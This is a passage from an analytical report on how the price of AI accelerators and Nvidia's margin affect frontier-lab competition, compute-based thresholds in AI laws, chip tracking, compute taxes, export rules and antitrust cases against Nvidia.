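There is little evidence from human behaviour, as opposed to mathematical models. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired 338 participants in a game where an unsafe move advanced a player 1.5 steps and a safe move 1 step. Players chose the unsafe move more often when they had fallen behind or when their opponent had just chosen it. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference. The findings about falling behind came from exploratory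 analysis after the planned tests had failed, and the players risked only their own winnings. Still, these findings suggest that cheaper chips could do harm by creating more rivals who are close behind but not level.

Competition can also produce too little entry. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that a firm may hold back from deploying AI to learn from its rivals' mistakes. It also finds that a race to the bottom is more likely when firms' technologies are similar, as they would be if followers mainly copied the leaders.

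### More rivals or more powerful leaders?

A market with few frontier labs is easier to supervise. Pilz and colleagues expect dangerous capabilities to appear first at the developers with the most compute, then spread as costs fall. Governments and leading labs can use the interval to prepare defenses, for example by finding and fixing software flaws. A price cut that helped everyone equally would leave the interval about the same length, but the capabilities would both appear and spread earlier.

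Having few labs also gives a great deal of power to each lab and to the government that regulates them. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to obtain licenses before giving foreigners access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. More labs near the frontier, especially in more countries, would make such a decision less damaging. If OpenAI and Anthropic did come to control most of the world's compute, their customers would have few alternatives, and a mistake by either company would affect far more people.

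A cut in Nvidia's margin to 50% probably wouldn't create many new frontier labs, since the resulting 28% increase in compute would do little for a company that needs ten times as much. It could matter more to companies such as SpaceX and Meta, which already own many chips and can either rent them out or train their own models. If rents fell back toward cost, SpaceX would give up less rental income by using its chips to train Grok. The number of serious competitors could then rise without any new company entering the race.

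## What would cheaper accelerators do to rules based on compute?

Several laws on frontier AI apply only to models whose training used more than a set amount of compute. If chips became cheaper, more developers could afford to exceed that amount, and regulators would have more companies to oversee. A more competitive chip market would also have more sellers, which could make it harder to track where the chips go.

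### Why regulators count compute

Compute gives an early, rough sign of which models need testing, because larger training runs tend to produce more capable models and developers know roughly how much compute they will use before they start. Regulating models according to what they can do would be more direct, but developers often learn this only after training, as Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*.

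*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) gives four reasons why compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms. Governments can detect large computing sites, they can keep chips from particular users, they can count chips and operations, and only a few companies make the chips.

Price has little effect on detection, because a data center's size and power use reveal it. Better chips do make a training run of a given size easier to hide, because they reduce both. Training a model with 10^26 FLOP in 100 days at 40% utilization takes about 29,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which draw at least 37 megawatts. With the newer GB300, it takes about 12,000 chips and 23 megawatts.

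Whoever holds a chip can refuse to let others use it, whatever it cost. Belfield suggests that governments use this power by letting only developers who accept oversight build up large numbers of chips. The threat of losing access works best when chips are scarce, because a developer cut off by one cloud company could more easily find another if chips were plentiful. A price cut during a shortage wouldn't weaken the threat, since it would add very few chips to the supply.

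Counting operations doesn't require prices either. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on two language models, multiplies the number of chips by the time used, the peak speed and the utilization. It estimates that the larger model took 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, based on about 88,000 chip-hours on Nvidia B200s. Assuming 30% utilization instead of using measured rates would have reduced the estimate by more than half. FLOP counts can therefore be quite uncertain, but chip prices don't affect them.

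The number of chip makers is more closely related to price, because competition between chip designers would lower prices. Sastry and colleagues reported that Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data center GPU design.

They also say that governing compute works better when compute is expensive, other things being equal. In early 2024, they wrote that 10^26 FLOP would cost at least $100 million from a cloud company, which only large companies could afford. But $100 million was their estimate for GPT-4's 2 × 10^25 FLOP. At their assumed price of $5.60 per H100-hour and 30% utilization, 10^26 FLOP would cost about $520 million. At $2 an hour, it would cost less than $190 million.

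### Thresholds in FLOP and in money

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). California and New York set their thresholds at 10^26 FLOP. AEI, a Washington think tank, reports in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that Illinois has also passed a law on frontier AI.

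Other rules have used the cost of compute, either alone or together with a FLOP threshold:

| Rule | Compute used in training | Money | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | over 10^25 FLOP | none | in force |
| California, SB 53 | over 10^26 | developer's yearly revenue over $500 million, for most duties | in force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | over 10^26 | developer's yearly revenue over $500 million, for most duties | takes effect January 1, 2027 |
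| New York, RAISE Act as first signed | over 10^26 | compute for the model over $100 million | replaced in March 2026 |
| California, SB 1047 | over 10^26 | compute for the model over $100 million | vetoed in 2024 |
| Michigan, HB 4668 | none | at least $100 million in a year and $5 million on one model | proposed |

The original RAISE Act also covered models trained on a frontier model's answers, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. Lawmakers dropped that provision and the cost test when they brought the act closer to SB 53. The Michigan figures come from the Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*.

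SB 53 bases some of a developer's duties on its revenue rather than the cost of its compute. Under the law's text (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), every developer of a model above 10^26 FLOP must publish basic facts about it and report serious safety incidents. Only those with more than $500 million in revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and summaries of their risk assessments. Cheaper chips could bring a small company over the compute threshold, but it would have only the lighter duties until its revenue passed $500 million.

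SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act valued compute at average cloud prices when training began, regardless of what the developer had paid. Under a rule based on actual costs, companies with their own chips could use more compute before reaching the threshold. Google pays about a third less to run its own TPUs than Anthropic pays to rent them, so it could use 55% more.

However, an average price is hard to determine. At 40% utilization, 10^26 FLOP takes about 28 million GB300 chip-hours. That comes to $64 million at the low end of the estimated base cost, but about $320 million at the $11.50 an hour that Google agreed to pay SpaceX. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) shows that the bill left the developer to reasonably assess the price.

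California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year and to favor ones that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. A FLOP threshold meets these criteria better than a cost threshold, because outsiders verifying a cost would need to know prices as well as the amount of compute.

### What happens when the price falls?

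The compute that a budget buys is the budget divided by the cost per effective FLOP. Suppose a chip has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second and runs at 40% utilization. At $2 an hour, $100 million buys 50 million chip-hours, or 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP. At $1.50, it buys 9.6 × 10^25. The hourly price would fall by this 25% if Nvidia's gross margin were cut to 50% and cloud companies passed on the whole saving.

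| Price per chip-hour | Compute that $100 million buys (FLOP) | Cost of 10^25 FLOP | Cost of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.80 | 5.1 × 10^25 | $19 million | $194 million |
| $2.00 | 7.2 × 10^25 | $14 million | $139 million |
| $1.50 | 9.6 × 10^25 | $10 million | $104 million |
| $1.00 | 14.4 × 10^25 | $7 million | $69 million |

Cheaper accelerators loosen a rule based only on cost. If duties began at $100 million, a 25% fall in price would let a developer use a third more compute before they applied. A price rise, such as the recent increase of more than 40% in spot prices, would tighten the rule even if nobody trained a larger model.

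SB 1047 would have covered a model only if its training run exceeded both 10^26 FLOP and $100 million, so cheaper accelerators would have loosened the rule only at prices below $1.44 an hour. At $2 or $1.50, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs more than $100 million, so the FLOP threshold determines which models the bill covers. Below $1.44, the cost threshold does. At $1, a developer could use up to 1.44 × 10^26 FLOP without crossing it.

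The bill would have adjusted its $100 million cost threshold for inflation. Starting in 2027, the state could have changed the FLOP threshold but not the cost threshold, according to Inside Global Tech. If general prices rose 3% a year and chips delivered 40% more compute per dollar each year, the compute allowed under the cost threshold would grow about sixfold in five years.

Cheaper accelerators lower the cost of crossing a fixed FLOP threshold. How many more developers could cross it depends on how many have budgets just below the old cost. For illustration, if halving the cost of a run doubles the number of developers who can afford it, and 12 can afford a $139 million run, then 16 can afford a $104 million run. Many companies that could afford such a run would still prefer to adapt an existing model. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) cites estimates that only a few models had crossed 10^26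 FLOP as of October 2025.

Ordinary chip improvements would bring those four extra developers under the rules within about ten months anyway. *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the law firm Orrick's guide to SB 53, says the yearly review is meant to deal with this.

The lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP is more controversial. In October 2026, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, criticized a draft federal bill that would use this threshold and that he said Anthropic had written. He warned that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). At $2 per accelerator-hour, reaching the threshold costs about $14 million, which a well-funded startup can already afford. If compute per dollar keeps improving 1.4-fold a year, it will cost less than $3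 million in five years. Sacks is therefore right that many more companies could afford to reach the threshold, but "most of Silicon Valley" is an exaggeration, since few software companies train large models from scratch.

Whether a threshold should cover more developers as prices fall depends on its purpose. If a certain amount of training compute produces a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, the model is just as dangerous when that compute is cheap. A FLOP threshold would still cover it, while a cost threshold might not. If the aim is to supervise only the leading labs, the threshold has to rise as those labs use more compute. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) argues for a definition that moves with the frontier.

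### Is it harder to track chips from more sellers?

Belfield proposes giving every advanced chip a unique number and recording its owner in a registry. Inspectors could then check a random sample of chips to confirm they were where the registry listed them. When Nvidia sold nearly all the chips, its sales records would have been enough to start such a registry. A registry now would also need to cover chips from AMD, Amazon, Google and Broadcom, as well as the labs' own chips.

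Chips that a company designs for itself are never sold to an outside customer, so a registry based on Nvidia's sales would have missed all of Google's TPUs. At the end of 2025, those TPUs had about twice the computing power of all the chips OpenAI used.

In one way, though, these TPUs are easier to track than Nvidia's chips. Most have stayed in Google's own data centers, where inspectors could find them and smugglers would have trouble getting them. That advantage will shrink as Google's partners sell TPUs in finished racks to customers such as Anthropic.

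More kinds of chip also make it harder to check how developers use them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that the EU and the United States rely on developers' own figures and have no independent technical way to verify them. Suppose a lab trains a model with 7 × 10^25 FLOP on TPUs in Google's cloud, then uses another 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning on Amazon's Trainium. The total is above California's threshold because SB 53 counts both stages, but neither cloud company's records would show that total. If regulators wanted chips to report their own use, each chip designer would have to build that feature separately.

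Tracking could begin further up the supply chain, where rival designers still depend on the same few suppliers. Even a chip that Google keeps for itself appears in TSMC's accounts. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three companies, while the sensitive goods in the nuclear industry each have 6 to 59 manufacturers.

The best place to count chips is probably where manufacturers join the processor to its memory, because the accelerator is then a distinct object that can carry its own serial number. Earlier in production, a wafer could still become phone processors, and the memory could go into many products. A regulator could check for missing accelerators by comparing the number finished with the memory makers' shipments.

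Governments would learn from this how many chips each designer received, but not who used them later or for what, so they would still need reports from data center owners. Sastry and colleagues suggest requiring cloud companies to identify large customers and report large amounts of computing. That would work for any brand of chip, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, so the number of cloud companies matters as much as the number of chip designers.

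Upstream tracking would also need cooperation between governments, because California can't inspect a factory in Taiwan. It would miss chips made entirely in China. If competing manufacturers such as Samsung and Intel produced more, that would add only a few companies to track.

Strict international agreements would rely much more heavily on tracking than current laws do. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals. The four that set specific compute limits all define them in physical units, such as FLOP or the speed of a computing cluster, instead of money. One would regulate training runs above 10^22 FLOP and clusters of more than 16 H100s. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilization, a run of 10^22 FLOP costs about $14,000. Price is already no barrier at that scale, so enforcement would depend on inspectors finding the chips.

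### Better algorithms and longer thinking

Cheaper chips let more developers cross a FLOP threshold. They don't make the models below it more capable, but better algorithms do. Recent estimates suggest that effective compute grows tenfold a year and training compute fivefold, which would mean that algorithms double what developers get from each operation every year. At that rate, a model as capable as one that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take only 1.25 × 10^25 in three years, far below California's threshold and close to the EU's.

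An early version of SB 1047 covered models trained with 10^26 FLOP and also models that matched what that much compute would have produced in 2024. Lawmakers later removed the second test and added the $100 million cost requirement, according to *sb 1047 is weakened*, a post on LessWrong. The change would have exposed the bill to falling prices as well as better algorithms.

Sastry and colleagues argue that compute thresholds can still identify the leading labs, because those labs will keep using more compute as long as it improves their models. Thresholds are less useful for finding every model with a particular dangerous ability. For example, AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took less than 10^23 FLOP to train. At the prices in the example, that much compute would cost under $140,000. Other researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 with one GPU and $200.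 A 25% change in chip prices makes almost no difference at these amounts.

Developers can also get more from a finished model by letting it reason for longer, or by generating many answers and choosing the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the compute thresholds it studied placed any duty on this use of compute. Cheaper chips would make this gap more important, since a lab could generate a third more answers for the same money if the price fell from $2 to $1.50. But the gap would exist at any price because it comes from what the rules count.

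### Could regulators ignore chip prices?

There is a good case that compute thresholds could still separate frontier labs from startups if chips became cheaper. The largest known training run took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, five times California's threshold, and the lab behind it would be well above that threshold at any likely chip price. Belfield expected frontier runs to reach about 2 × 10^29 FLOP by 2030, with hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. A startup could not afford such a run even with a 25% discount.

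Governments can also act without using compute as a criterion. The United States restricted Anthropic's models directly in June 2026, as Woodward and Rogoyski describe, and chip prices did not affect that decision.

This argument is convincing for rules aimed at the leading developers. It is weaker for thresholds that stay fixed for years, because each fall in the cost of compute lets developers further behind the frontier cross them. More small developers would mean more work for regulators and more places from which a dangerous model could leak. But a cut in Nvidia's margin would add to this problem only once, while improvements in chips add to it every year.

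California would have to raise its threshold from 10^26 to about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP to keep covering the same developers after a 25% fall in accelerator prices. It might have to raise the threshold fivefold every year to keep up with the growth of the largest training runs. The European Commission can adjust the EU's threshold fairly quickly because it doesn't need a new law, according to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025). California's process is slower. Lawmakers removed a power that would have let the attorney general adjust which developers SB 53 covers, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The Department of Technology must send its first recommendations by January 1, 2027, but the Legislature will have to pass any change.

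## Could governments slow or steer scaling through the price of accelerators?

A government could use a tax on accelerators or an antitrust case against Nvidia to try to change chip prices, which compute thresholds take as given. Whether this slowed AI would depend on how many chips the labs got, and a higher price doesn't always reduce that number.

### Proposals for a compute tax

Taxing AI became a mainstream idea in American politics in 2026. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists a tax on computer equipment and a tariff or export fee on AI chips, alongside taxes on electricity, profits and the tokens that models produce.

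Supporters want different things from these taxes. Gordon and Patel write in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here* that Senator Ron Wyden's August proposal included a new excise tax to help the workers and communities most affected by data center construction. PYMNTS reports that Andrew Yang, a former presidential candidate, wants the revenue to go straight to ordinary people. *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (Albrecht, 2026) quotes the economist Simon Johnson, who supports a compute tax as a way to slow automation.

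Gordon and Patel point out that a compute tax can't both slow AI much and raise a lot of money, because a tax that sharply reduces computing leaves little to tax. Revenue would also shrink as training became more efficient.

Nvidia sold $89 billion of data center products in the quarter to July 2026. If sales continued at that rate and the United States could tax half of them at 10%, it would raise about $18 billion a year, less than a tenth of 1% of the country's GDP. That would do little for the national debt or for millions of displaced workers. But it would be over 300 times the $55 million minimum that Congress set aside for AI research at NIST, the federal standards agency, in fiscal 2026. Faivre and Cen (2026) give the $55 million figure in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* and argue that paying for oversight is one of the best reasons to tax AI.

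A tax meant to pay for harm should equal the damage from each extra unit of the taxed activity. Faivre and Cen think this works for a data center's electricity and water, which utilities already measure, but they call estimates of catastrophic risk inherently speculative. The risk also doesn't rise steadily with compute the way a car's emissions rise with the fuel it burns. The first lab to reach a dangerous capability adds much more risk than one that later trains a similar model, yet both would pay the same tax per FLOP.

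Many economists dislike compute taxes because businesses use computing to make other things, so a tax would also raise costs for drug discovery and weather forecasting. Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, argue that such taxes discourage useful investment as long as people still account for most consumption, but they make an exception for taxes on the monopoly profits of companies that produce compute. Economists like this kind of tax best because it wouldn't reduce supply, but for the same reason it would slow AI less than other compute taxes.

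*AI Deceleration (or Acceleration) by Taxation* (Choi and Connell, 2026) proposes a tax on AI use that would rise when real wages fell and become a subsidy when they rose. This protects against a wrong guess about AI's effect on jobs, but a model can become dangerous while wages are rising, and the subsidy would then encourage its use.

### Who would pay?

The simple chip market used earlier to compare full factories with expandable ones also shows who would pay a tax. A chip costs $10,000 to make, and frontier labs and other buyers each want 500 fewer chips for every $1,000 added to the price. Suppose the government taxes each chip $10,000.

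| Market | Price including tax (before → after) | Chips sold | Labs' chips | Who bears the tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factories can make only 20,000 chips | $50,000 → $50,000 | 20,000 → 20,000 | 15,000 → 15,000 | the seller |
| Factories can expand, one seller | $40,000 → $45,000 | 30,000 → 25,000 | 20,000 → 17,500 | half each |
| Factories can expand, many sellers | $10,000 → $20,000 | 60,000 → 50,000 | 35,000 → 30,000 | the buyers |

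In the first row, the seller can't pass the tax on, because buyers already pay as much as the chips are worth to them. Its profit falls from $800 million to $600 million, and the labs get as many chips as before.

This stops being true if the tax is high enough. Competing sellers would keep selling all 20,000 chips until the tax reached $40,000, the difference between the price and the cost of production, but a single seller would start holding chips back once the tax passed $20,000. At $30,000, for example, it would earn $225 million by selling 15,000 chips at $55,000 each, but only $200 million by selling all 20,000.

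Probably $45 to $58 of every $100 in Nvidia's sales is economic rent, meaning profit beyond what it needs to keep supplying chips. A 10% or even 25% tax would therefore be unlikely to reduce the number of chips it sells during the current shortage. Nvidia might still raise its prices, but labs could afford to pay more, and other buyers would stop buying first.

A tax that only frontier labs paid would slow them even when factories are full. With a $10,000 tax, the seller's price would fall to $45,000, and the labs would pay $55,000 including the tax. They would buy 12,500 chips instead of 15,000, and other buyers would take the remaining 2,500. If compute grows threefold a year, that would set the labs back two months. Governments that want to slow frontier AI during a shortage therefore need to tax its developers more heavily than other buyers.

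Taxing compute is harder than taxing chip sales because labs get their compute in several ways. Faivre and Cen consider a tax on buying data center compute, which would cover both training and serving users. A company could avoid it by building its own data centers, as Google does, unless the tax also covered compute that a company supplied to itself. A token tax would be easier to collect but would miss most training. It would have missed more than two thirds of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026.

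### How long would a tax delay training?

If factories could expand and buyers paid the whole tax, a 25% tax on Nvidia's products would raise the total cost of a data center by about 11%, because those products make up about 44% of that cost. The table converts such increases into months of compute growth.

| Tax, if buyers pay all of it | Rise in the cost of compute | Delay at 3× growth (months) | Delay at 5× growth (months) |
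|---|---|---|---|
| 10% on Nvidia's products | 4% | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 25% on Nvidia's products | 11% | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| 100% on Nvidia's products | 44% | 4.0 | 2.7 |
| 100% on all compute spending | 100% | 7.6 | 5.2 |

Even a tax that doubled the cost of compute would delay labs only once, by less than eight months. To keep compute growth down, the tax rate would have to keep rising. If labs' budgets stayed on the same path, cutting growth from threefold to 1.7-fold a year would take a tax on all compute of about 73% in the first year, 200% in the second and 420% in the third.

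Removing tax breaks would have a smaller effect. Leddy explains in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* that Wyden's staff suggested ending 100% bonus depreciation for data centers. Bonus depreciation lets a company deduct the full price of equipment from its taxable income immediately instead of over several years. At a 21% tax rate and 8% interest, spreading the deductions over about five years would make servers roughly 3% more expensive to own, equivalent to about a week of compute growth.

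Opponents also argue that a national tax would move computing without reducing it. ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026), an article from a Washington think tank, says that AI companies are already looking at sites in Brazil, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates. This is a strong objection to a tax on American data centers. While chips are scarce, a chip that goes to Brazil instead of Texas is still used to train models, so the world's total computing stays the same.

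Taxing Nvidia on every chip it sells, wherever the buyer is, would prevent this. But the tax would push buyers toward TPUs unless it covered those too, including the ones Google doesn't sell. The US Constitution's ban on export taxes could also be an obstacle.

### Fees, tariffs and export licenses

The US government already charges for some chip sales, mainly those to China. In April 2025, it banned sales of Nvidia's H20 and a similar AMD chip to China, then agreed that summer to allow them in return for 15% of the revenue. The Tax Policy Center called this an export tax in effect and said it appeared to be unconstitutional.

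Permission from the US and Chinese governments affected Nvidia's H20 sales far more than the 15% fee did. On a product that sells for $100 and costs $25 to make, a 15% fee cuts the seller's gross profit from $75 to $60. That is still much better than a ban, so the fee gave Nvidia little reason to sell less. But Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter to October 2025, because Beijing had discouraged Chinese companies from buying them.

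In January 2026, President Trump imposed a 25% tariff on imports of advanced chips. Reason's *Trump's 25 Percent Tariff on Chip Imports Is Really an Export Tax* (2026) notes that the duty falls on chips bound for China. Factories in Taiwan make these chips, which pass through the United States on the way. Chips for American data centers are exempt, so the tariff doesn't raise the price that American labs pay.

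A seller that paid the whole 25% tariff itself would still make $50 on a $100 product. Nvidia would therefore want to sell as many chips as the two governments allowed, so export licenses probably limit the volume more than the tariff does. If the exemption for American data centers ended, the tariff would set labs back by about a month of growth at most, and by much less during the shortage.

The newest rule involves no payment. Since November 19, 2026, data centers that use advanced American chips have needed a license to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, even if the data center is in another country. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), sellers now also need licenses to send the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer belongs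 to an American company. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the aim is to stop Chinese companies from renting chips they aren't allowed to buy.

A Chinese lab that can't get a license faces the equivalent of an unlimited tax on chips. The rule also makes chips slightly cheaper for everyone else. If the excluded companies would have bought 1,000 of the 20,000 chips in the example at any price, the price would have to fall by $1,000 for the remaining buyers to take those chips. Frontier labs elsewhere would get half of them, so a rule that slows Chinese labs may slightly speed up American ones.

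It is too early to know how much computing the rule will move. The bureau gave no estimate when it announced the rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026). Overseas cloud companies with many Chinese customers will bear much of the cost because they have to replace those customers, though the shortage should make that fairly easy.

### Antitrust inquiries into Nvidia

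Competition authorities could push prices in the other direction. Hess (2026), in *Nvidia under probe by US justice officials over Hugging Face acquisition*, reports that the US Justice Department has been investigating Nvidia's business practices for years. Seyfferth (2026), in *Semafor*, a German summary of reporting by the news site of that name, says three of the department's cases may concern Nvidia, one of which is an antitrust investigation.

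The department is also looking at two recent deals. One is a $17 billion agreement that gave Nvidia a license to the technology of Groq, a startup that designs inference chips. Nvidia also hired Groq's founder. Stanciuc (2026), in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, reports that officials want to know whether Nvidia chose a licensing agreement to avoid an antitrust review. This deal matters most for chip prices because it may have removed a future competitor.

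The other is Nvidia's $12.9 billion purchase of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Officials are asking whether the deal would give Nvidia control over an important way of distributing AI, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). If Nvidia used the site to favor software that runs best on its own chips, customers would find it harder to switch to other chips.

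In the European Union, the French competition authority seems closest to a decision. It said in July 2026 that its long investigation of Nvidia was almost complete (Stanciuc, 2026, *France’s antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*). The European Commission approved Nvidia's purchase of the software company Run:ai in December 2024. In September 2025, China's market regulator made a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the country's antimonopoly law and the conditions of its 2020 purchase of Mellanox, which makes networking equipment. The regulator said it would investigate further.

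These inquiries are unlikely to produce an order to cut prices. American antitrust law allows a company to charge high prices if it won its position fairly. European law can treat excessive prices as an abuse, but such cases are rare. A successful case would more likely ban terms that keep rivals out, such as the requirement to use almost only Nvidia equipment at the Ohio campus where OpenAI will lease capacity. Prices would then fall only as fast as other sellers could get their chips made.

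Antitrust cases are also slow. The Justice Department sued Google over its search business in October 2020, and the court decided on remedies in September 2025. A case against Nvidia that began in 2027 and took as long would end in 2032, probably after the chip shortage has ended.

### Is Nvidia's margin a useful brake?

Lower prices are a normal aim of antitrust law, but people who think AI is advancing too fast may not want them. Nvidia's margin raises the cost of compute for most developers worldwide, without requiring a treaty, a legal definition of AI or a vote in Congress. Nobody can avoid it by moving a data center to another country. The margin would delay training more if labs' budgets stopped growing, because cutting it to 50% would then bring training forward by nearly nine months. If the margin fell, a legislature that had refused to tax compute would be unlikely to replace it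 with a tax.

The main objection is that Nvidia keeps the money and doesn't have to spend any of it on safety. Much of it goes to shareholders, and some goes into frontier labs, which helps them scale up. Nvidia also sets its prices to earn as much as it can, so it would have a reason to cut them if demand weakened. People who want AI to slow down therefore can't rely on Nvidia to keep prices high.

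High prices also burden safety researchers, who are the wrong target. A university group studying how to control AI systems pays Nvidia's margin too, and it can't outbid OpenAI when chips are scarce. Within a lab, an hour of accelerator time costs as much for safety testing as for training a more capable model.

The objection is stronger than the case for leaving the margin alone, because a tax could keep compute just as expensive without a monopoly. Suppose competition cut the price of a $100 product to $67 and the government added a $33 tax. Labs would still pay $100, so they would scale no faster. At that rate, a tax on sales of $89 billion a quarter would give the public about $29 billion that now goes to Nvidia.

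If an antitrust case lowered prices and no tax followed, a one-third price cut would bring frontier training forward by at most a month or two at recent rates of growth, or by five to six months once budgets had stopped growing. That risk is a reason to prepare a tax before the case ends, but a weak reason to drop the case.

### Prices or direct limits?

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a more direct way to slow AI down. Labs would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one, and the government could block risky training. The AI Futures Project forecasts that this would delay full automation of AI research by about two months.

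If growth is threefold a year, a tax would need to raise the cost of compute by 20% to set labs back two months. If it applied only to Nvidia's products and buyers paid all of it, the rate would have to be about 46%. In a shortage, even that might not reduce the labs' compute. A waiting period would work whether or not chips were scarce, and it would apply again to each much stronger model, whereas a fixed tax would delay labs only once.

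Labs can also treat a tax as a fee and carry on, an objection that Faivre and Cen discuss. This is a serious problem when a megawatt serving customers costs $12 million a year and brings in up to $50 million, because a 100% tax would raise the cost to $24 million and still leave up to $26 million.

Direct limits are also more reliable when regulators misjudge demand. In the example with many sellers and expandable factories, a $10,000 tax per chip reduces sales from 60,000 chips to 50,000. If better models then led labs to want 10,000 more chips at every price, sales would return to 60,000 despite the tax. A cap would keep sales at 50,000, but the price would rise to $30,000. Unless the government also taxed the chips, sellers would keep the $20,000 difference between that price and their costs, as Nvidia keeps its margin now.

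Taxes have practical advantages over a waiting period, however. A waiting period needs a rule for what counts as a much stronger model, and inspectors have to find out whether a lab is secretly using such a model. It also binds only the labs in countries that adopt it. Governments can use ordinary sales records to tax chips, and a tax may be easier to pass. Faivre and Cen note that the US Senate can approve tax laws by a simple majority through budget reconciliation, while most other bills need 60 of its 100 votes to overcome a filibuster.

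Governments could also use a tax to reward labs for accepting direct limits. Congress could, for example, tax compute at 10% and exempt labs that observed the waiting period and let outside experts test their models. Without the exemption, Anthropic would pay about $1.8 billion a year at its rate of spending in the first half of 2026. A lab that refused the conditions would pay more for compute than rivals that accepted them, which would put it at a disadvantage even when the total number of chips was fixed.
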